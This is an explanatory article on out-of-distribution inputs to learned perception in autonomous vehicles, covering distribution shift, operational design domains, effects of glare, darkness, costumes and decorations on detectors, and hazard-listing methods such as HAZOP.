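# Handling out-of-distribution inputs in learned perception for safety-critical systems

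## What it means for an input to be out of distribution

Learned perception software uses a model fitted to examples to identify objects and their positions from sensor data. Developers use it in driverless taxis, trains, farm machinery and industrial robots. They collect recordings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), label what the recordings contain, and adjust the model until its output matches the labels. The model usually does well on scenes that resemble the recordings. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training examples, or resembles too few of them for the model to learn from. The model still produces an answer for such an input, and a wrong answer can lead the machine to injure someone.

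Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a six-year-old in a dinosaur costume who is crossing a residential street at dusk on Halloween. The taxi's developers trained its model on a large set of street scenes. The situations in that set, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. Adult pedestrians are probably common in it, children less common, and children after sunset rarer still, while children in dinosaur costumes may be missing altogether.

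Whether the dinosaur counts as OOD depends on the training data, and hardly at all on how odd it looks to a person. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines an input x with label y as a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. Adding examples of a condition to the data therefore stops it from being a corner case. The paper objects that older catalogues list situations people find difficult and ignore what the training data contain. One catalogue classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet according to the paper, the self-driving systems that BMW and Daimler had by 2025 operated only in traffic jams. The definition can't be applied directly to the raw training set, because no new camera image matches a training image pixel for pixel, so its probability is always zero. Someone has to smooth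 the data into a density and decide how close to zero is close enough.

The taxi also has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions its makers designed it for. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on road-vehicle hazards that arise without any broken part, uses the term and notes that the conditions can be spatial, temporal, intrinsic or environmental. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) stated on 14 August 2026 that the ODD of its driverless service in California includes every speed limit and every type of roadway open to ride-hailing, from freeways to driveways. Its Denver service runs around the clock, according to Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (2026). An ODD that broad includes a residential street at dusk on Halloween, and whoever is crossing it.

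A stated operational design domain (ODD) is not evidence that the system can handle everything inside it. In August 2026, the ODD of Waymo's driverless cars included freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and within a week the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions.

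### How the mix can change

A distribution shift is a difference, in kind or frequency, between the inputs a system receives in operation and those used to train it. If x is the input and y is its correct label, then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) how often each label occurs, and p(y|x) how likely a label is given the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the main kinds of shift according to which of these quantities changes.

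In a **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also trace such shifts to blurred cameras, heavier fog than expected, situations too dangerous to record, and a car built for American roads but shipped to Britain. Costumes can cause covariate shift too, since they change how people look, but an annotator would still label a person in a dinosaur costume "pedestrian". In all these cases, the model was trained on few or no similar inputs.

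In a **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x|y), the way each class of thing looks, does not. More children are out after dark on 31 October. Leave the costumes aside for a moment and put all these children in ordinary coats: no single image is then odd in any way, and a model can still go wrong, because the weight it should give to faint evidence depends on how common children are. Bayes' rule has the form

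p(child | x) = p(x | child) · p(child) / p(x)

Suppose a child at the kerb produces a certain dim, low shape four times as often as a bin or a shrub does. If 1 in 50 objects at the kerb is a child on a normal evening, the chance that this shape is a child is 4/(4 + 49), or about 8%. If 1 in 5 is a child on Halloween, the chance is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. A model fitted to normal evenings will still estimate a chance near 8% on Halloween.

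In a **concept shift**, p(y|x) changes. For most of the year, a human shape in a front garden is almost certainly a person, but in late October it may well be a plastic skeleton, so the correct label for the same pixels can differ. The immediate problem is that a self-driving taxi brakes for decorations. If the developers fixed this by training the model to disregard figures on lawns, the taxi could fail to brake for a child, which is worse.

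These kinds of shift overlap. Hodge and colleagues define concept shift with p(x) held fixed, but the skeletons change p(x) by adding human shapes to the street. The garden could also be called a label shift, because "decoration" becomes a common label and, by Bayes' rule, p(y|x) changes too. Hodge and colleagues' own drawing of label shift goes beyond a change in frequencies by adding a new class, which would fit an inflatable ghoul that the model has no label for. The names are still useful because the remedies differ. Photographs of costumed children help with the covariate shift but not with the skeletons, where a single picture may no longer be enough to tell a decoration from a person. The model then needs other information, such as the date or whether the figure ever moves.

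Schmidt and colleagues divide these inputs differently, by how much of the image is affected. Fog or failing light changes the whole image, while an unfamiliar object changes one patch and leaves the rest looking normal. The dinosaur at dusk may involve both kinds of change. It doesn't fit their formulas well, because they require an unfamiliar object to have a new label as well, although their text allows for unfamiliar versions of a familiar category.

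### Inside the ODD and outside the data

Hodge and colleagues draw the relation between an ODD and a model as nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. It contains C, the ODD. C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has captured, and M has holes, marked B. They illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector for the European market; the Halloween cases in the table are analogies.

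| Region | Why the model may fail there | Traffic sign | 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | The makers never meant the system to operate there | A Chinese sign | A costume parade on a closed road, if the ODD excludes closed roads |
| In C, outside M | Too few examples, or faulty ones | A rare sign found in only a few training images | The child in the dinosaur suit |
| B, a hole in M | The examples existed but training did not capture them | A sign lost when developers tuned for the best overall score | Witches who appear in the data and still go undetected |

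The child dressed as a dinosaur is therefore in distribution with respect to the ODD and out of distribution with respect to the model. This kind of mismatch is almost unavoidable. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) separates the ODD as people describe it, in terms of weather, road features and traffic participants, from the distribution of sensor data, which consists of pixels and laser points. The description can always be made more detailed by adding illumination, colours and textures, but the combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so nobody can write them all down. A draft of a related ISO standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), has headings for rainfall, snowfall, illumination and traffic agents. A developer could fill in every heading truthfully, including pedestrians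 and dusk, without having any images of a child in a dinosaur costume.

Collecting more data narrows the gap between the training data and the street but cannot close it, because any sample is finite and some road users are rarer than others. Abrecht and colleagues point out that there are fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians, and this imbalance carries over into recorded data. Conditions also change after recording stops, as seasons turn, sensors age and fashions change. When electric scooters arrived, many detection datasets had no examples of them, and a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians.

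An ODD check therefore can't be relied on to detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. A taxi that compared its position, speed, rainfall and light level with the stated conditions would detect no violation as the dinosaur stepped off the kerb. Such a check is suited to detecting mismatches between the ODD and the place of deployment. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls the place of deployment the target operational domain and notes that it may contain conditions outside the ODD. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires other methods, which examine the input or the model's response to it.

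### Different kinds of gap

"Not in the training data" covers several situations that call for different responses. The clearest account for a non-specialist is in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years. Koopman pictures training data as points on a plane, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days.

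An input can be out of distribution because it falls between clusters of training data. For example, a model trained on fully dry and fully wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp road without puddles as one or the other. Dusk would fall in a similar gap if most of the recordings came from midday and midnight.

A point can also lie far outside both clusters, as a frozen or flooded road does, and then the model has nothing to extrapolate from. Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis after an incident during extreme weather in San Antonio in April 2026, according to Il Messaggero's *Robotaxi, Waymo sospende i servizi in autostrada negli Usa*, and later suspended service in several cities while it worked on recognising flooded roads. A person in an inflatable suit that hides their head and legs might be similarly far from any pedestrian in the data.

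In both cases the collection missed a condition that more driving in the right weather would have supplied. A very rare event, however, can be missing even from a sound sample. Koopman compares this to studying lottery tickets. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets will probably find no prize of a million dollars or more, and the odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, yet the big prizes exist and matter more than anything in the sample. Severe crashes are also rare and important, but they are losses rather than prizes. A careful developer could drive for years without recording a child in a white sheet who sits down in the road to count sweets, though such an event is plausible. Each event like this is improbable, but there are so many of them that their combined risk is hard to dismiss.

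The last of Koopman's gaps consists of familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian rests a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the sign flips to "slow". A live child standing still in a garden full of plastic figures poses the same difficulty. A developer who checks the data object by object will not notice that such combinations are missing.

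Koopman also argues that an edge case is whatever the training data under-represent, however common it is on the street. Examples include parkas in summer, ice cream trucks in winter, and people in bright yellow clothing, whom an early perception system had trouble detecting. This agrees with the formula of Schmidt and colleagues, and it means that the rarity of a situation doesn't excuse a failure to handle it. Koopman adds that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect is, by definition, an encounter with something it was under-trained on. That seems too simple, because the holes marked B in the Hodge diagram can exist where examples were available but the training procedure failed to capture them. In those cases, collecting more of the same data may not help.

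### From an unfamiliar input to an unsafe vehicle

Safety engineers need to connect a gap in a model to harm on the road. ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a limit of the design, rather than a broken part, that can lead to unsafe behaviour. The term covers both incomplete specifications, such as one that omits an uncommon road sign, and inadequate technical capabilities, such as a sensor whose range is too short.

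A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world that turns a functional insufficiency into unsafe behaviour. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is poor perception accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the misclassification.

Abrecht and colleagues trace the steps from one to the other for perception models, and the same steps can describe the dinosaur example. The developers trained the model on too few costumed pedestrians, which left it with a functional insufficiency. The suit triggers this insufficiency, perhaps only in combination with the dusk. The model then reports no pedestrian, an error that ISO calls an output insufficiency. If nothing else in the vehicle compensates for the error, the hazardous behaviour follows: the taxi does not slow down.

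An OOD input does not always lead to an error or to harm. A model may correctly classify something it has never seen before. Abrecht and colleagues mention a harmless error, in which the model mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping for a different sign that also requires stopping. Similarly, a taxi whose model took the dinosaur for a large dog might brake just as hard. OOD inputs make errors more likely, and developers have to measure how much more likely for each condition.

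### Conditions with a date

Some OOD inputs are predictable, although much of the worry about OOD inputs concerns things that nobody thought of. For example, developers know a year ahead that costumes and skeletons will appear on Halloween, and roughly where. They can buy the costumes, test for them, or restrict the service that evening, so a failure to prepare is harder to excuse than it would be for an input nobody had imagined.

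The data are still scarce. If trick-or-treating lasts three hours a year, a fleet that recorded evenly around the clock would capture it in about one of every 2,900 hours of recording. A developer who finds the recordings inadequate in November has to stage the scenes, simulate them, or wait twelve months for real ones.

Timing also changes the risk to a fleet. Vehicles that run the same software share its gaps, and a festival reaches them all within a few hours, whereas most triggering conditions reach them one at a time, on different streets and days. Il Messaggero put Waymo's traffic at around half a million rides a week in the spring of 2026, or some 70,000 a day. On 4 July of that year, about a dozen of its cars were trapped in San Francisco after the fireworks, some until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving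 Cars* (2026). Traffic, crowds and road closures were to blame, so this is weak evidence about perception, but it shows that an event on a known date can disrupt many vehicles at once. Robotaxi companies fall back on remote assistants, who advise or instruct a vehicle that asks for help. Koopman warns that companies need enough of them to cope when many cars run into trouble in the same hour.

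## How light, decorations and clothing cause perception errors

Dusk or a costume can cause a perception error in two ways. The sensor may fail to record the information, for example when glare turns part of an image white. The model may also misread what the sensor recorded because the training data contained too few similar examples. More training examples can correct the model's misreadings, but they do little when the sensor missed the information. In that case, the vehicle needs another sensor, better light or a lower speed.

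### Misses and false detections

A detector gives each candidate object a score, and the vehicle treats the object as real if the score is above a threshold that the developers choose. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, such as a child who scores too low to be detected, but increases false detections, such as a plastic skeleton detected as a pedestrian.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, links missed detections to a failure to react to real hazards and false detections to phantom braking, in which a vehicle brakes for a hazard that isn't there. Phantom braking is usually the milder outcome, but a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars in 2021 because false detections could make them brake suddenly, according to Gizmodo's *Apparently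 Some of You Need a Halloween Reminder*. A model can also detect a pedestrian but mislabel them. If it labels them as a stationary object, the vehicle may plan its path as though they will not move.

A late detection can be as bad as a miss. Vassilev and colleagues estimate the stopping distance in metres from the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction coefficient f of the road:

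stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). If the detector first reports a child at 35 metres, the car can therefore stop in time only on the dry road.

### Low sun

Once a camera pixel has collected all the light it can, it gives the same maximum value however much more arrives, so a pale coat and the bright road behind it come out identical. A shorter exposure keeps the sky within range but leaves a person in the shade nearly black. Light also scatters and reflects inside the lens, which puts streaks and spots on parts of the picture far from the sun. *PaniCar* (2025) lists manufacturing imperfections and fine scratches from everyday use among the causes of this lens flare, so a worn camera may perform worse than the new one that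 recorded the training data.

Winter makes these problems more common because the sun stays lower. At noon on the winter solstice, it is about 15° above the horizon in London and 29° in San Francisco. When the sun is at 5°, a child 1.2 metres tall casts a shadow nearly 14 metres long. Such long shadows create strong edges on an empty road and hide people standing in them. The evidence that they cause false braking is thin. One example is a Tesla owner, mentioned by Gizmodo, who blamed a passing bird's shadow.

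Few studies have measured how glare affects perception of road scenes. *FlareX* (2025) shows images in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind lens flare, or labelled bicycles as motorcycles, but identified them correctly after software removed the flare. These are selected examples, given without an error rate. *PaniCar* called the effect of flare on detectors underexplored because earlier work had mostly judged image quality, used steady light from street lamps and examined single images.

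Better numbers come from mobile robots. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested robots that map obstacles from depth measurements. With a standard mapping method, the false-obstacle rate rose from 0.9% at the lowest glare level to 43% at the highest. Emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per ten metres, and the success rate fell from 100% to 28.6%. A method that gave less weight to unreliable depth readings raised the success rate to 91.4%. These robots differ greatly from a car at 40 km/h, but the result shows that glare can create false obstacles as well as hide real ones. For cars, missing a real obstacle is the greater worry, and it is also the concern in the US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare.

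Lidar supplies its own light and detects only a narrow band of wavelengths, so sunlight adds noise and shortens the sensor's range but doesn't normally stop it from detecting the scene. Sunlight has practically no effect on automotive radar.

### Darkness

Light arrives in discrete photons, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count fluctuates by about √N. That is 1% of the count at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. If a dark costume differs in brightness from the hedge behind it by 5%, the difference is well above the noise at 10,000 photons but below it at 100. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise along with the difference.

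Brightening a night picture can still help because, as *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) explains, it makes the picture look more like the daytime pictures that existing models learned from. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that most available data is from daytime. Darkness therefore removes information and also makes what remains less like the training data.

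*AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that look for people in drone pictures during search and rescue. Under simulated low light, the performance of three detectors with very different designs fell sharply to about the same level. To check the simulation, the study ran one detector on 300 real pictures taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The night pictures came from a different dataset than the training pictures, so darkness was not the only change. People also usually cover few pixels in drone pictures, so this detection rate is not a reliable estimate for a car with headlights.

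Vassilev and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five detectors on the images. The main set covered 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction. Among the weather settings, fog and low sun reduced detection the most, but "low sun" is misleading because the lowest setting put the sun 10° below the horizon, which is night. The study also tested severe sun glare, but with an altered stop sign that the detectors handled badly even in clear weather, so it can't isolate the effect of glare.

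In one of their simulated runs, in clear daylight with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the detectors' average score did not pass the required 0.75 until the car was within about 13.5 metres. On a rainy night with the same kind of obstruction, the distance was about 12.5 metres. The car needed 25.5 metres to stop, so it would have overrun the sign both times. The ambulance caused nearly all of the delay in detection, and the rainy night shortened the distance by only about one more metre, although at night the score also dropped from 0.68 to 0.55 as the car drew closer. One pair of simulated runs proves little in general, but it shows that weather isn't necessarily the main cause of a failure in bad weather.

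Crash records also show that darkness matters. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a common feature of ordinary cars, cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. These findings come from *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

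Lidar and radar work as well in the dark as in daylight because they emit their own signals. Thermal cameras also work in the dark because body heat makes a person stand out from the street, though an inflatable suit would probably weaken that contrast. Headlights affect cameras but not radar, which may be why IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* left out the one radar-only car when describing how eight SUVs performed in the dark with high and low beams.

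### Reflective clothing and three cars

Kidd and Spivey (2024) report the best public experiment on clothing at night in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. All three relied on forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. The mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road under 0, 10 or 20 lux of road lighting; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. It wore all black, all white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints. These combinations gave 24 conditions with low beams. Two more conditions used high beams, with the mannequin in black and no road lighting.

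The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 trials, the CX-5 in 88% of its 59 and the Forester in 2% of its 53. The IIHS figures below show the average percentage by which the CR-V and the CX-5 slowed with low beams.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
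| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Forester stopped in time in every trial except one, which used the strips at 10 lux. With the mannequin in black and no road lighting, high beams improved the Honda's result from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips. At 0 lux the Honda didn't slow for any outfit, so that result can't be attributed to the strips. Its result at 20 lux is evidence of an effect, because there it slowed by 39% for black clothes and 62% for white. The Mazda's result is clearer, since at every light level it slowed for every outfit except the strips. More light on the mannequin did not reliably help, as the Honda did worse with white clothes at 20 lux than at 10.

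Retroreflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, so the strips look very bright while the black cloth between them stays dark. A human driver recognises a walking person by how the bright joints move. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered separate pieces rather than a complete human form. This is a guess, as they had no access to the software. It fits both mechanisms, because the picture contains less of the body and a body in bright segments is probably rare in the training data.

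Radar should have detected the mannequin whatever it wore, because makers design such mannequins to resemble a person on radar as well as visually. Two of the three cars had radar, and two of the three hit the mannequin in more than four trials out of five, so at least one car with radar hit it that often. A car may not brake even when its radar picks up an echo, for instance because its software requires the camera to confirm a pedestrian first.

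Kidd and Spivey's tests of three cars with one mannequin show that clothing alone can keep a commercially available braking system from responding to a pedestrian, but they don't establish how common the problem is. The percentages are not crash rates, because they depend on which outfits and light levels the researchers chose. Each condition got at most three trials, fewer if a car's response was consistent, and Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests. The mannequin was an adult, so the results don't apply directly to children. A driverless taxi has more sensors than these cars and no driver to fall back on, so its developers will probably set its thresholds differently.

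In the standard IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in the night version of that test. Kidd and Spivey worry that standard mannequins encourage narrow designs that handle the test dummy well but other pedestrians less well.

They also left open whether real work clothes, with strips on a bright fluorescent fabric, would cause the same trouble. AAA, the American motoring association, partly answered this in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It drove four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 40 km/h towards a crossing mannequin, five times each per condition. At night the cars avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in 13 of 20 when it wore a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. With the fluorescent clothes, the Chevrolet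 Malibu improved from one run in five to three and the Tesla Model 3 from four to five, while the Honda Accord fell from two to none and gave no warning. The Toyota Camry avoided the mannequin every time in both outfits. By day the Accord also stopped every time for both outfits, so neither the work clothes nor the darkness alone can explain its complete failure.

AAA's data also show why a collision is an imperfect measure of perception. In daylight, with the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the Tesla gave a warning in all five runs but never applied its automatic brakes, and it hit the mannequin twice. The system had evidently detected something and failed at a later step.

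### Costumes and yellow coats

A costume changes a person's outline, proportions and gait, often all at once. Detectors respond to combinations of edges and textures associated with the label "pedestrian" in training, such as a head above shoulders above two moving legs. An inflatable dinosaur costume puts a snout where the head should be, hides the legs and turns the walk into a waddle. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) already attributed the difficulty of detecting people to their varied clothing and poses, and *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) trained detectors for unusual pedestrians using artificial "imposters".

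There seems to be no published controlled study of costumes comparable to Kidd and Spivey's track tests of jackets. Google once had costumed children move around its parked cars, but to collect examples, not to measure an error rate. The closest evidence is therefore from the outfit with reflective strips, which resembles a skeleton costume with reflective bones on black cloth or a dark costume with reflective tape added. It is unknown whether a current robotaxi would have trouble with either costume.

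Physics gives some idea of what the other sensors would register. Lidar measures the surface of the suit, so it returns a dinosaur-shaped cluster of points at the correct distance. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, which mostly pass through thin dry fabric and reflect from the body inside. It also measures speed directly, including that of the swinging legs. A foil robot costume would instead reflect radar strongly, though a flat sheet of foil may reflect it away from the car.

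Colour can mislead a model even in a perfect image. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently its developers had not trained it in rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothes. If nearly everything yellow in the training data is a road sign, a model can lower its training error by learning that yellow means sign, and without pictures of people in yellow, training does not penalise this rule. Adding such pictures would correct the problem, but more light would not. Koopman mentions the case in a footnote, without data or the name of the system, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs.

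### Skeletons, gravestones and string lights

Some decorations are shaped like people, and a camera image alone may not reveal the difference. Lidar can tell a flat poster from a body, but it helps less with a life-size figure, which has a human shape in three dimensions. A hollow plastic figure returns a weak radar echo and doesn't move. However, automotive systems often discount stationary echoes because streets are full of them, so the lack of a strong moving echo doesn't rule out a child standing still. The clearest difference between a figure and a person is heat, which few cars measure.

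The public evidence on decorations is mostly videos. In 2025, a man filmed his Tesla's display showing pedestrians among the gravestones of a cemetery at night. Gizmodo put the video's audience at about 11 million. Shortly before, he had made a similar video as a paid advertisement for Halloween decorations, which the display reportedly showed as people. In a 2021 video, the object shown as a person was apparently a vase of flowers.

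These clips are weak evidence because the man had a reason to keep only the spooky takes, and nobody knows how many gravestones the car passed without displaying a figure. A figure on the display also doesn't prove that the car would have braked, since the display may not match what the driving software acts on. The videos make it plausible that such false detections happen, but they don't show how often.

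String lights cause a smaller version of the same confusion. By day, a camera can see a traffic signal's dark housing and pole. At night the housing may not be visible, and the lamp then looks much like a red or green bulb on a nearby balcony. Lidar and radar can detect the housing but not the lamp's colour. A map of the real signals would help, unless the signal is temporary. *TigAug* (2025) describes a way to test traffic-light detectors by adding synthetic weather, lens flare and other camera effects to real pictures, or by changing the signals' position and state. A developer could add festive lights in the same way.

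Blinking lights may be harder for perception systems to handle than steady ones. *PaniCar* studied the flashing lights of emergency vehicles and found that object trackers, which follow detections from one frame to the next, did not fix the perception errors these lights cause. Bulbs on a hedge are much dimmer, so their effect may be negligible.

### Benchmarks of unusual objects

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the standard historical reference for unusual objects. It uses 1,500 scenes picked from more than a million recorded by cars in Germany, Singapore and China, and labels nearly 6,000 objects that were both unusual and in or near the car's path. It scores detectors by average recall, which is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the predicted box fits the object. The best detector scored 12.8% on these scenes, against 40.4%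 on ordinary scenes.

That number is less bad than it seems, because more than 90% of the objects belonged to classes such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones, for which many of the detectors had no label. The dinosaur is closer to another group in the data, unusual examples of familiar classes such as pedestrians and vehicles. The same detector scored 27.5% on that group, or 58.1% under the most lenient requirement for bounding-box accuracy.

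Li and colleagues found their candidates partly with lidar. They removed the ground points, grouped the rest into clusters, and used the camera image to discard background and familiar objects. When used as a detector on a subset of the scenes, this procedure found 44.9% of the large unusual objects, while a conventional camera detector found 8.3%. The procedure did not have to name the objects, and a cluster of points in the road may be enough for a vehicle that only needs to avoid driving into something.

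The 12.8% comes from 2022 detectors and may not reflect what detectors achieve today. Those detectors mostly worked from a fixed list of classes, whereas developers can now use models that accept a description in words, such as "person in a dinosaur costume". Li and colleagues were already using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to suggest labels for the objects. Newer designs have not solved the problem of darkness. In *AegisBench*, the transformer-based detector's performance fell to the same level as that of the two older types of network.

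## Listing unusual conditions and tracing them to hazards

Developers can test for an unusual condition, such as costumed children at dusk, only after someone has listed it. Safety engineers compile the list from the ODD specification, prompts published by other engineers, guide words, and the calendar of each city where the vehicle will drive. They then work out what harm each condition could lead to and how often perception may fail in it.

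### Building the list

The developer first writes the ODD specification. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for writing one, arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy, with headings for static attributes, such as signs and road geometry, and dynamic ones, such as weather, illumination and traffic agents. Under each heading, the developer states what the vehicle has to cope with, such as how much rain, how little light and which kinds of road user. Working through the headings prevents ordinary omissions but rarely identifies conditions as unusual as pedestrians in Halloween costumes.

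In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) offer more specific prompts, which they collected while working on autonomous vehicles. Under road users they name street festivals, parades, funeral processions and temporary structures. They list children among the people who may not follow the rules of the road, and falling leaves among the things that cause false detections. One prompt concerns objects that don't move when expected to, which fits a child standing still among plastic skeletons. They also want developers to record which conditions are rare but still inside the ODD. They point out that in a large fleet, "unlikely" things happen frequently to some vehicle.

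These prompts don't include clothing or decorations, though "street festivals" and "children" should make most people think of both. Koopman and Fratrik say their own list is almost certainly incomplete.

Guide words help a team find conditions that no existing list contains. They come from HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a method that engineers developed in the 1970s and the process industries still use widely. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes a version in which a team divides the system into elements, picks an attribute of one element, and combines it with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" or "other than". In a chemical plant, combining "less" with "flow" might suggest a blocked pipe. The team then works out what could cause the deviation and what could result from it.

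In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the HAZOP method to computer vision. Their analysis follows light from its source through the air to an object, into the camera and on to the algorithm, applying guide words at every stage. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year on it and produced more than 900 entries.

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines a stage, an attribute and a guide word to describe an unusual condition. For example, "light sources", "number" and "more" give a scene with more lights than the developers expected. One entry lists overexposure as a result, and another lists a lack of shadows, which can confuse algorithms that rely on them. For a street in December, a developer might add lamps that resemble traffic signals. At the object stage, "other than" applied to shape gives a person without a person's outline. "Part of" gives a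 body that appears to the camera only as separate parts, like the mannequin with reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests. Firework smoke falls under the air stage, and a scratched lens under the camera stage.

The results depend heavily on who takes part in the analysis. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) says this about HAZOP in general and adds that the number of deviations grows very quickly when analysts go into too much detail. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) started from a checklist of 1,470 entries, kept the 954 that concern images and safety, then worked through eight kinds of image change.

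Combining conditions makes the problem much larger. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, develops a stop-sign detector as a worked example for BSI. The example varies only six features (rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign), but with three or four levels each, they make 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants data for every viable combination and for all classes of sign. With 43 classes, that would be 74,304 combinations to cover with about 52,000 images. Excluding those that can't occur, such as strong glare in dense fog, would help, but many of the rest would still have one image or none. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to cover, and conditions that occur together on a known date are a sensible place to start.

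### A calendar for each city

The list needs input from people who live in each city, because customs vary even for events with a well-known date, such as Halloween. Some American cities and advocates have pushed to hold trick-or-treating on a Saturday regardless of the date, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Sharing the Road on Halloween*. A company that operates in two cities may have to prepare for two different evenings.

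Street closures also change from year to year. NewsChannel 5's *Nashville neighborhoods close a record 71 streets to traffic* reports that 71 Nashville neighbourhoods closed their streets to cars for Halloween in 2026, 73% more than the year before. A map of the 2025 closures would have lacked at least 30 of them. A resident may also know which street tends to put up motorised skeletons, or where the school parade crosses the main road.

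A calendar for an American city might contain entries like these.

| Date | Condition | What changes in the input | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October, from about 5 p.m. | Trick-or-treating | Unusual outlines, more children after dark, human shapes on lawns | Children, and drivers behind a car that brakes for a skeleton |
| Early November | Clocks go back an hour | The evening rush hour moves into darkness | Commuters on foot or on bicycles |
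| Late November to early January | Festive lights | Coloured and blinking lamps near traffic signals | Anyone crossing at a junction |
| December and January, early and late in the day | Low sun along east–west streets | Glare, long shadows | People between the car and the sun |
| January or February | Lunar New Year dances | Several people under one cloth body with many legs | Dancers and the crowd around them |
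| 4 July | Fireworks | Flashes, smoke, crowds in the road | Spectators walking home |

### Conditions that people would not think of

Every entry in the table describes the world as people understand it. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to relying on such descriptions because a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it fails may differ from those that people find difficult. Their example is street art on a building, which an object detector labelled as a bus. They fear that a detailed list creates false confidence, and that adding edge cases and data will at best prevent a few more failures.

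The reflective strips support their case. The strips kept the Mazda in Kidd and Spivey's tests from braking, yet most people listing night-time hazards would include dark clothing and suggest reflective tape as the remedy.

Their example of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is less persuasive. An automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle after its software repeatedly changed its classification of her. A person pushing a bicycle is easy to list in ordinary language, so a better list might have helped.

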